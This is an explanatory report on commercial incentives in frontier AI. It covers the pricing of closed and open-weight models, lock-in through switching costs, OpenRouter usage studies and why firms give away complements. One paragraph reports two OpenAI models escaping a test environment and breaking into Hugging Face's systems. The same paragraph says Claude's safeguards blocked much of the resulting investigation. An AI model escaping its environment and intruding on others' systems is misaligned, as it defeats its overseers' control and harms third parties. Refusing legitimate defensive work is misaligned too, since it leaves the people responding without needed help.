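# Commercial incentives in frontier AI: when firms lock customers in and when they share models and tools

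## What AI firms sell and what they can share

Frontier developers are firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai compete with them from China. Training such a model costs a great deal before it earns anything, and firms usually recover the money by charging for use. Yet many of them also give away complete models, the protocols that connect models to other software, and programs for testing models. Software companies have combined selling and sharing for decades. Linux and Android are free to copy, and very profitable products run on both.

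### Renting a model and running one

Suppose a small company builds an assistant for reading contracts on Claude Opus 5.5 and sells it to law offices. The company is a deployer, a firm that adapts another firm's model and offers the result to users. Opus 5.5 is a closed model, which customers can use only through Anthropic's service or a licensed host. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its price in October 2026 as $4 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $20 per million written. An assistant that reads 500 million tokens a month and writes 50 million would cost the company $3,000 a month. Anthropic sets that price and can change it, retire the model, refuse to serve the company, or alter which requests the model will answer. The company can see the model's answers but cannot inspect how they were produced.

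The company could instead download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published this model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers, on 4 November 2026. Moonshot's own service charges half the price of Opus 5.5, but the company can also run the model on its own machines or pay another host, within the limits of the licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Anyone already running DeepSeek's weights elsewhere could carry on at the old cost. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers cannot change or retire weights that a user already holds, and for the same reason cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

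Control over refusals also matters in practice. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because it resembled hacking. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that the company then made more progress with a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, running from downloadable weights.

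Access to a model's weights only partly helps a deployer inspect it. The deployer can probe the weights and fine-tune them on its own documents, but it cannot find out what the developer trained the model on. It therefore cannot fully explain an answer or check the reasons for trusting it.

### Degrees of openness

Developers can stop at several points between these two cases and full disclosure. In May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) published a non-binding scale with four degrees of openness, all of which involve free release of the weights and the code needed to run them. "Weights available" means the licence restricts use, for instance by purpose, country or type of business. "Open weights" means the licence permits any use, inspection, change and redistribution. "Open source AI" adds the training code and the training data, though a developer may describe rather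 than release data that it legally or technically cannot share. "Open source AI with open data" allows no such exception. In ordinary usage, an open-weight model is any model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever the licence restricts.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has its own definition of open-source AI. That definition requires developers to share the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how they assembled it. The Open Source Initiative has noted that the G7 tier is somewhat stricter about data.

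By that definition, commercial "open source AI" hardly exists. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information that the definition requires. Permissive licences are much more common. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* counted them on half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report. A developer that has already released a model's weights gives up little more by adding a permissive licence, whereas publishing the full data recipe would help rivals build their next model.

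Some models are released in full. The European Open Source AI Index's most open models include Olmo, from the non-profit institute Ai2; Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative; and YuLan-Mini, from a school at a Chinese university. None of these institutions relies on selling models for its income. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives an example of research that the extra disclosure makes possible. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and used saved stages of training to track how the model memorised or forgot them, which nobody could do with Kimi.

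### Public, club and private goods

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether an owner can keep people out. A public good, such as the light from a lighthouse, is not used up, and nobody can easily withhold it. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, is not used up either, but only members get it. If one customer has a private good, another does not, and the owner can refuse to provide it.

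A model's weights are stored as a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. While the developer keeps the file secret, the model can serve as a club good for subscribers. Once the developer publishes the file, the model becomes a public good in practice, because copies spread and no one can recall them. A licence can make some uses unlawful, but it doesn't stop people from copying the file.

Computing capacity is a private good, because a processor busy with one customer's work is unavailable for another's. How useful a free model file is depends on how much of that capacity the user has. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", or about three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, several times what one graphics processor holds. Mozilla found that the best model a user could run on a single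 server scored ten points below the top score on a leading capability index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below. In its survey of 1,411 developers, the most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27 per cent. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough.

Protocols, the agreed rules by which programs exchange messages, are closer to pure public goods than model weights are. They need very little computing power, and each new user makes them more useful to the others. A firm could limit a protocol to paying members, but it would then have fewer partners to connect to.

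Some parts of AI testing can be shared more freely than others. Evaluation software, which gives a model tasks and scores the results, can be copied as freely as any other program. But test questions become unreliable once they are public, because developers can train on them or on close imitations. Testers therefore often deliberately make the questions a club good, shared only within a small group.

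Reports of security vulnerabilities also go to a limited group first, because attackers can read them as easily as defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment that shows how little time defenders have when a report comes out too early. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once users have the fix, publishing the report widely does much more good than harm.

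### Where the money comes from

Whether a firm can afford to give something away depends on what else it sells.

| Kind of firm | Examples | What customers mainly pay for | An open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sellers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Subscriptions and metered use of closed models | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
| Cloud firms | Amazon, Microsoft | Rented computing and hosted models | Amazon's Ergo (2026) |
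| Chip makers | Nvidia | Processors and the systems around them | A compressed GLM-5.2 (2026) |
| Advertising firms | Meta, Google | Access to users' attention | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
| Chinese laboratories | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Metered use of their own models | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) |

The categories overlap. Google, for example, sells advertising, cloud computing and access to closed models. A firm's category also does not determine what it will release. Meta and Alibaba had both published the weights of earlier models, but the research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through paid access.

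For a model seller, the model is the product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attributed it to coding and other agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out long tasks. A free model of equal quality would directly threaten that income.

A model is a complement to what a chip maker or cloud firm sells, meaning that people value those products more when the model is cheap or good. Open models use chips whenever they run. Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March.

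The Chinese laboratories are puzzling because they sell the same models they publish. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October and promised the weights within twelve days. In the meantime it was the only seller, and it charged double for a faster version. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that one motive for releasing the previous model, K3, was to let it spread far beyond the machines Moonshot can supply. Other companies in this position charge for adapting a model to one customer or for building agents on top of it.

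Open models have so far brought in little revenue relative to how widely they are used. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that they accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use but 4 per cent of the revenue. Lower prices explain part of that gap, so it does not show that sharing was a mistake for any particular firm.

### How far open-weight models trail

How much a firm can charge for a closed model depends on how good the free alternatives are, and at the end of 2026 the best free alternative was about three months behind the best closed model. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.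 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

Kimi's delay depends on the date used to measure it. Kimi was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access and 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap grew by a day each day after that.

Other measurements give longer delays, partly because they define catching up differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient because Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the gap rose to six months.

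The choice of tests matters even more, as estimates for one model show. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, placed it 2.2 months behind the first closed model with an equal score. AISI found that it matched a model five months older on short security tasks but did worse than one seven months older in a long simulated attack on a company network. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used its own benchmarks and estimated a lag of about eight months.

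Private tests generally show a larger gap than public ones. In 2026, open models trailed by eight to ten months on several benchmarks with private questions, compared with four to six months on public benchmarks. The most likely reason is that their developers train harder for the public tests, and Epoch AI warns that its own estimate of the gap may be too small for this reason. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosts, and hosting faults can lower the scores. This could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling.

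The lag between open and closed models also depends on the subject. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performed as well on security work as closed models had half a year earlier. None of these methods can account for models that closed developers have built but not released.

Analysts disagree on whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. The Artificial Analysis tracker shows it falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026, while Epoch's average rose from three months to four. Cloutier and colleagues offer an explanation that could reconcile such findings. They argue that the gap widens when a closed developer releases a new kind of model, then narrows as others work out how it was done. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning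 model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, the two models that began the agentic period. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a halving with each era, which fits Opus better than GPT-5.2. They also report that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still preferred Fable for daily work.

A fair estimate of the gap in December 2026 is therefore three months on broad public tests and perhaps six on private tests and security work, though the private and security figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the longer-term course depends more on economics than on ability. Closed developers may pull ahead because their many customers give them feedback to train on.

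### Two predictions

A lead of three to six months is valuable but short, so it can support two opposite predictions about profit-seeking firms.

One prediction is that AI firms will lock customers in. A developer that knows a free model will soon match its own has reason to raise switching costs before then, meaning the money, work or quality a customer would lose by moving elsewhere. If this is right, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 should include tools and stored data that work with only one firm's models, customers who stay when an equally good but cheaper model appears, and stricter terms on things that were once free.

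The other prediction is that firms will share. A firm gains by giving something away if doing so increases demand for the scarce thing it sells or weakens a rival that charges for what it gives away. If so, chip makers and cloud firms should share more than firms that depend on selling models, developers that are behind should share more than those that lead, and things that help everyone but raise no particular firm's sales should be underfunded.

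## How customers become locked in, and how far this has happened in AI

### A low price first, a high price later

Switching costs exist in many markets. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the examples of moving a bank account, learning a new software package and giving up an airline's free flights. The effect of these costs on prices is easiest to see by comparing the periods before and after a customer commits.

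Suppose any supplier spends 10 a year to serve a customer, the customer needs the service for two years, and changing supplier after the first year would take the customer time and work worth 4. In the second year a rival can offer the service for 10, but the total cost to the customer would be 14 once switching is included. The present supplier can therefore charge about 14, keep the customer and earn 4 above its costs. Suppliers can foresee this, so each will accept a loss of up to 4 in the first year to sign the customer, and competition pushes the first-year price towards 6. The customer pays 6 and then 14, for a total of 20, which is the same as it would have paid without a switching cost.

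Klemperer uses the term "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing for offering customers a discount at first and overcharging them once they are locked in. In the simplest models this does customers no harm, because the early discount makes up for the later overcharge. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that competition to sign up customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, and is sometimes fiercer.

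An early discount may not make up for a higher price later if customers do not foresee that price. For example, a less efficient supplier that spends 11 a year on each customer and uses a format nobody else can read could charge 8 in the first year and 14 in the second without losing money. A competitor with an open format and no switching cost charges 10 each year. A customer who compares only first-year prices chooses the first supplier and pays 22 over the two years instead of 20.

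It can also fail when newcomers cannot win enough customers to cover the cost of entering. In a simple example, every customer already uses an established supplier that charges 14. A newcomer can provide the service for 8, but switching costs each customer another 4, so moving would cost them at least 12 in all. If the newcomer enters, the established supplier can keep every customer by cutting its price to just under 12. The newcomer then earns nothing to cover the cost of entering. If it foresees this, it stays out and the price remains at 14.

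Entrants do better in a growing market. An established supplier that must charge old and new customers the same price will often keep that price high, because cutting it would reduce income from existing customers. This leaves room for an entrant that sells only to new customers. The number of buyers of AI models has grown very fast, and developers mostly publish one price list for everybody, so both conditions apply.

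Klemperer says most theoretical models imply that switching costs raise profits and leave society worse off, but in 2005 there was little convincing evidence from real markets. One reason is that lock-in is hard to see in prices. If the customer in the first example also thought its supplier's product was worth 3 more than the rival's, the supplier could charge 17. An outsider would see one firm charging 17 and another 10, but could not tell how much of the difference came from lock-in and how much from quality.

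### What a deployer would have to redo

The company that reads contracts with Claude Opus 5.5 has written long instructions for the model and tested them on sample contracts until the answers were reliable. Another model will respond differently to some of those instructions. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) list this tuning of prompts and workflows to one model among the likely reasons customers stay. This reason applied to many businesses in 2025, because writing better prompts was the most common way for businesses to adapt a model (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures).

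Prompts are only text, though, so the company can take them to any supplier. The main expense is retesting them, and some retesting is needed even when the company moves from one Claude model to the next. Only the extra work of leaving Anthropic counts as a cost of switching supplier.

Stored information makes switching harder in another way. A chatbot with a record of a user's projects and preferences gives better answers than a new one without it. Developers can also leave a conversation's history on the provider's servers and send only the newest message, which saves effort but makes it harder to continue the conversation with another firm's model. Rivals can make switching easier if users can get their information out. Anthropic, for instance, lets users import memories from other chatbots into Claude.

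Agents probably lock customers in more than prompts do, because an agent needs software that gives the model tools, limits what it can access and keeps track of a long task. *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, argues that switching costs compound as businesses build workflows, skills and agents around one model. This was still mostly a forecast in November 2025, when Tully and colleagues counted only 16 per cent of large companies' deployments, and 27 per cent of startups', as systems in which a model plans, acts and adjusts to the results. Agent work has grown a great deal since, and switching costs have presumably grown with it.

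The software around a model can belong to a different firm from the one that trained the model. Cursor, a program for writing code, works with models from several developers. Tully and colleagues credit part of its success against Microsoft's GitHub Copilot to letting programmers use each strong new model as soon as it came out.

A deployer that fine-tunes a closed model cannot move it elsewhere, because the provider keeps the tuned weights. If the deployer switches providers, it can reuse its training examples but must pay to train and check a new model. With an open-weight model, the deployer can keep the tuned weights and move them between hosts. This source of lock-in seems to have weakened among large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that they have moved away from fine-tuning towards better prompts and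 using different models for different tasks.

Cloud contracts can tie a customer to one seller of models without tying it to a particular model. Suppose a company has promised to spend $1 million with a cloud firm this year and has used only $700,000. It already owes the other $300,000, so using a model on that cloud costs it nothing extra until that money runs out, while buying from an outside supplier would add to its spending. The effect on model choice depends on which models each cloud carries. For most of 2025, Amazon and Google sold access to Anthropic's models and Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Microsoft then added Anthropic's models. Each such addition makes it easier for customers with a cloud commitment to change models, but it does not lower the price. Nagle and Yue found Claude Sonnet 4 on sale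 through five channels at exactly the same rate.

Subscriptions can tie a model to its developer's own software. Heavy users often pay much less under a flat monthly fee than they would by the token. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped third-party coding programs from drawing on Claude subscriptions, so people who preferred those programs had to pay by the token or switch to Anthropic's own. A flat fee loses money on people who run agents all day, so Anthropic had a reason for the limit besides lock-in. Still, users who learn Anthropic's program will have to learn another one if they leave.

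Other firms try to attract customers by making it easy to switch. DeepSeek designed its service to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can try it by changing little more than an address and a model name. OpenRouter is a marketplace that offers many firms' models through one interface. In November 2025 it offered more than 500 models to over 4 million developers and charged a 5.5 per cent fee on the credit they bought. The contract company, with its bill of $3,000 a month, would pay $165 a month to be able to change models almost at will. According to Mozilla, Stripe, a payments company, agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter.

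### Better and cheaper, but unused

Economists have also used OpenRouter to measure this, because it shows open and closed models side by side. Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage for every model on the platform from May to September 2025 and matched them to test scores. Closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens and about 96 per cent of the revenue. Open models cost roughly a sixth as much, weighted by use, and scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science.

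Customers might sensibly be using closed models for harder work, which those averages would not show. Nagle and Yue therefore looked for closed models that were both worse and more expensive than an open one on sale in the same week, and found many. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B did better than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and programming problems and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. When Nagle and Yue adjusted for price and test scores, open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

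They then calculated that average prices would fall by about 70 per cent if everyone using one of these outclassed closed models moved to the better and cheaper open one. Applied to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion for 2025, this gives the study's best-known figure of $24.8 billion a year in savings that customers passed up.

The $24.8 billion is a rough guide. It assumes that the whole market behaves like a platform with about 1 per cent of it, and that test scores capture everything a customer cares about. Nagle and Yue say they cannot distinguish switching costs from brand loyalty, ignorance or unmeasured quality. They also note that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model. Those customers were slow to leave an old model, not necessarily avoiding open ones. Nagle has an interest in the subject because he advises the Linux Foundation, which supports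 open-source projects, as its chief economist. Nagle (2025), *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, presents the results as a reason for the foundation to promote open models.

The study is most informative about technical lock-in. On OpenRouter, developers can switch models by changing a name in their code, and other companies run the open models. Incompatible interfaces and the work of running servers therefore cannot explain the low use of open models there. The need to retest prompts is still a possible cause, as are differences in quality, lack of trust and inattention.

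Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied the same platform through December 2025 and added records of which models each business customer used on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and Fradkin was also affiliated with Amazon. They too found that open models were about 87 to 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones with equal test scores. But they also found that customers switched models quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among developers at some point in the year.

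Much of the switching was from one model to its successor. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. This could be because switching within a model family is easier, or because people who like one Claude model also like the next.

Closed AI models usually kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and Claude 4 Sonnet launched at almost the same price as Claude 3.7. This differs from the pattern in Klemperer's economic models. A steady price can still become a bad deal, because alternatives get cheaper so fast. The lowest price for a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, so a customer who stayed with an old model at a constant price paid more and more above the going rate.

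### The traffic moves

Open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter barely grew between the start and end of 2025. Demirer and colleagues put it at about 25 per cent of tokens in January, 45 per cent in August and 25 per cent again in December. Tunguz (2025), an investor, put the peak at 35 per cent, and Nagle and Yue put it at 30 per cent. The estimates probably differ because the three analyses treat free use and unclassified models differently. All three found that closed models kept most of the traffic even though they were far more expensive, which Tunguz took as evidence that their developers could still charge high prices for important work.

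In 2026 traffic shifted towards open-weight models. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports that in one snapshot they handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. That month DeepSeek also passed Google in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

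Token counts overstate how many people switched to open models. Business Standard (2026) notes that open models do a disproportionate share of coding and agent work, in which a single task can use a huge number of tokens, while closed models still dominate everyday chat. Much of the growth in open-model use may also come from new projects, since lock-in holds existing work in place but does little to stop a developer from starting the next project on a cheaper model. Still, whatever kept OpenRouter developers on closed models in the summer of 2025 was too weak to keep most of the platform's tokens on those models for another year.

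Lisk (2026) used 27 weeks of OpenRouter traffic to estimate how users respond when one model's price changes. If a typical model becomes 1 per cent more expensive, use of another model in the same group, open or closed, rises by about 0.126 per cent, while use of a model in the other group rises by only 0.008 per cent. Both responses are small. But if the difficulty of leaving a supplier were the main barrier, moving from Anthropic's closed models to Google's should be about as hard as moving to DeepSeek's open ones. The difference suggests that users see open and closed models as different kinds of product, which is more consistent with concerns about quality or trust than with lock-in to one firm.

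### Where the 88 per cent comes from

A common claim is that three companies hold 88 per cent of business use of AI in the United States. The figure comes from a Menlo report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues, which gives Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent of spending on large language models in 2025. For the report, an independent research firm asked 495 US decision-makers between 7 and 25 November what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo then weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and compared the results with published financial figures.

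Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which it ranks first, and in OpenRouter. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and their survey of 100 very large companies puts OpenAI first with about 56 per cent of spending. Both firms disclose these interests. They surveyed different kinds of company, so the contrast does not prove that either result is biased, but it does show how unreliable any single number is. Langfuse, whose software records how applications use models, found yet another ranking in its customers' data.

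| Source and date | What it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, mid-2025 | Business use | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | Applications of over 20,000 organisations | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% |
| Menlo, November 2025 | Spending by US businesses | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | Spending by 100 very large companies | not given | about 56% | not given |

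The earlier Menlo figures come from *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), and the Langfuse figures come from *State of LLMs September 2025* (Langfuse, 2025). Menlo's total for the three companies rose from 77 to 88 per cent in about half a year. Some of that increase may be real, but the mid-year survey covered only 150 companies, so differences between the two groups of respondents could explain part of it.

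Shares of spending also understate how much customers use cheap suppliers. If a company sent half its tokens to closed models and half to open ones at a sixth of the price, the open models would receive only 14 per cent of its spending. Menlo's figure for open models in November was 11 per cent, down from 19 per cent a year before. That figure is now old, and in September 2026 DSHR's Blog (2026) cited an analysis in which closed American models were losing business customers to cheaper Chinese open ones.

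Even if the 88 per cent figure was accurate, it would be weak evidence of lock-in, because the three companies' shares changed so much. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 per cent to 40 per cent. Total spending grew many times over in those years, so OpenAI could have lost that share without losing any customers, but its early lead gave it little control over where businesses spent new money.

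### Several suppliers, one favourite

Businesses that already use a second supplier can leave the first more easily. Of the 100 companies in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81 per cent were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. Mozilla found that half of developers who add AI to their applications used both open and closed models, while 29 per cent used only open ones and 21 per cent only closed ones. Fradkin (2025) had already found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once.

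A firm can test a model without depending on it. More than half of firms in the Azure records still used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues read as a sign that the firms were experimenting. The records are a poor guide to whether firms used models from rival developers, because they cover only Azure, where most models at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that used two versions of GPT counted as using several models, while a firm that used GPT on Azure and Claude through Amazon might have counted as using only one.

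A company can benefit from having a second supplier even if it gives that supplier little work. If it has tested Gemini on its contracts, it knows roughly what switching would involve and can say so when it negotiates with Anthropic. This bargaining pressure doesn't show up in usage records.

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching costs are rising. Their evidence is that many of OpenAI's customers keep using older models that "work well enough", whereas 75 per cent of Anthropic's customers had one of its two newest models in production. Customers who stay with an adequate old model may be locked in, or they may sensibly be avoiding the new errors and testing that an upgrade brings. OpenRouter's *State of AI* describes a similar pattern, in which some early users of a model stay with it far longer than those who arrive later. Perhaps those users would find it hard to leave, or perhaps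 the model was the first to do their job well.

### Other reasons to pay more

Customers may stay with closed models because the models are better in ways that public tests miss, rather than because they are locked in. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the best improvements in closed models do not show up on public tests. Some tests that are closer to professional work do show closed models ahead. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on one of them, which under the usual scoring formula means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. On another, which asks a model to find several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 per cent.

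A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price when people must check the work. The contract company would save $1,500 a month by moving from Opus 5.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs half as much. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, five extra hours a month spent correcting mistakes would cancel the saving.

Even a modest switching cost can keep the same company from switching. Suppose an engineer needs three weeks, at $3,000 a week, to adapt the prompts and check the results. The switch would then take six months to pay for itself, and by then both models would probably have successors. A customer with a bill a hundred times larger would recover the same $9,000 in about two days.

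If one-off switching costs were the main barrier to using open models, large organisations should use them more than small ones do. SlashData (2026), which ran Mozilla's developer survey in May 2026, did not find this. Among developers using closed models, the share with a model in live use rose from 54 per cent at small businesses to 73 per cent at large enterprises. Among those using open models, it rose only from 53 to 57 per cent. This does not rule out lock-in, because large organisations also have more systems to change and more people who must approve the change. But it points to needs that grow with size, such as security reviews, support contracts and someone to hold responsible.

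Several of those needs concern trust. According to Menlo figures quoted in Willison (2024), businesses that changed models in 2024 most often cited security and safety (46 per cent), just ahead of price and performance. Over a third of the companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed preferred closed models, citing data security, quality and a lack of in-house expertise. Some of the distrust is mistaken. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign interception of their queries to a Chinese model even when the model ran on their own machines. Chinese open models had only 1 per cent of business use in Menlo's November survey, although they were already popular with startups.

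The work of running a model oneself explains part of the gap in live use. Mozilla compared developers who had given up open models with those who still used them. Both groups cited cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had given up open models complained more about operational problems. Across the whole survey, 24 per cent named maintenance as a difficulty and 23 per cent named deployment, hosting or scaling. A deployer can avoid most of this work by paying a specialist host, which usually still costs much less than using a closed model.

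None of these explanations fits all the evidence. Operating costs cannot explain the pattern on OpenRouter, and lock-in to particular suppliers fits poorly with how fast the leading models there changed. Quality and trust probably explain most of what businesses paid above the price of open models in 2025. The work of retesting after a switch was probably a smaller factor, and it mattered most to customers with modest bills. Agents may make the difficulty of switching more important, because a business that uses them has much more to rebuild when it switches.

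The most useful further evidence would be records from businesses that buy from many suppliers, with old and new projects listed separately. A business held back mainly by lock-in should keep its old projects on closed models but start new ones on open models, while one that doubts the quality of open models should avoid them for both. Blind trials on a company's own tasks would measure quality directly. Adoption of Amazon's Ergo would help test whether trust is the barrier, because businesses that mainly object to Chinese developers should adopt it more readily than Kimi, even though Kimi scores higher.

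Model retirements would also be a good test of lock-in. When a developer withdraws a model, the customers using it must adapt and retest their systems whether they stay or leave, so switching to a rival takes less extra work than usual. If departures surged at those times, that would be strong evidence that switching costs had kept customers from leaving sooner.

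## Why firms give away one product to sell another

A firm can also earn more by lowering the price of something else its customers need. Joel Spolsky, who ran a small software company, gave the best-known version of this idea in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He argued that large, profit-seeking companies were paying teams of programmers to write free software because they sold complements of that software. Similarly, a Miami hotel gains from a price war between airlines because cheaper flights bring more visitors.

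Spolsky advised companies to encourage such price wars in the markets for products used with their own. Microsoft did this in the 1980s, when it licensed an operating system for IBM's first PC but kept the right to sell it to others. Hundreds of manufacturers copied IBM's machine and undercut one another, and Microsoft sold its operating system to them.

### Chips at 60 or at 100

Suppose 1,000 buyers will each pay up to 100 for chips and a model together, and neither is any use to them alone. If a model costs 40, chip makers can charge each buyer at most 60, or 60,000 in total. If an equally good model is free, they can charge each buyer up to 100, or 100,000 in total, so the free model is worth up to 40,000 to the chip industry.

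Suppose one chip maker pays 20,000 to train that model and gives it away. With 80 per cent of the market, it gains up to 32,000 and comes out 12,000 ahead. With 30 per cent, it gains only 12,000 and loses 8,000 overall. It breaks even at a 50 per cent share, which is the model's cost divided by the whole industry's extra income. Large sellers of a complement therefore have the strongest reason to pay, while small ones do better if they wait for another firm to pay.

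If no seller is large enough, perhaps nobody will pay for the model. Two chip makers, each with 40 per cent of the market, would gain 16,000 apiece, too little for either to fund the model alone, although both would profit if they split the cost. For this reason, Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, expected company subsidies for free software to stay limited unless the firms that benefit form a consortium.

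The 40,000 is also an upper limit. If chips were interchangeable, their makers would undercut one another and the buyers would keep the savings. The free model must also be a good substitute for the paid one. If buyers value it at 15 less, because it is weaker or because they would have to retest their prompts, they will pay only 85 for the chips to run it. The industry then gains 25,000, and a chip maker needs 80 per cent of the market to break even. Spolsky saw the same problem with StarOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office. Changing programs took effort, and small differences were enough to put people off.

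Cheaper complements can also bring in new buyers. Suppose another 1,000 people would pay only 60 for chips and a model together. They buy nothing while the two cost 100. Once the model is free, chip makers can keep their price at 60, sell to all 2,000 people and take in 120,000. This is more profitable than raising the price to 100 as long as each extra chip costs less than 20 to make.

Lerner and Tirole set two conditions for a company to profit from releasing its own software. The release must raise its profit on a complementary product, and that increase must exceed what the company would have earned by selling the software. A chip maker with no income from models easily meets the second condition. A firm that sells the model in the example for 40 would give up 40,000 in sales, and the extra profit from even a large chip business might not cover that loss. The second condition also explains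 why a firm with a failing product is more tempted to open its product than a market leader is.

Intel is their example of a firm that gains from other people's free software. If the free operating system Linux replaced Windows on PCs, buyers would pay less for the whole machine. Intel could then sell at least as many processors at the old price, or raise the price if that were more profitable. Its profits would rise even if it contributed nothing to Linux.

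### IBM's billion dollars for Linux

IBM at first failed the second condition. West (2003) recounts in *How open is open enough* that throughout 1998 the company's strategists had no plans to support Linux because it threatened sales of IBM's own high-margin operating systems. That year, programmers at IBM Germany adapted Linux to IBM's mainframes without official approval. In early 2000, IBM announced support for Linux on all its servers.

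By then IBM had less to protect in operating systems. It had spent heavily on OS/2, its own operating system for PCs, but had lost that market to Microsoft. It also had to maintain a different operating system for each family of servers, whereas Linux could run on all of them. IBM was better off with a free system that no rival controlled than with Microsoft controlling the market.

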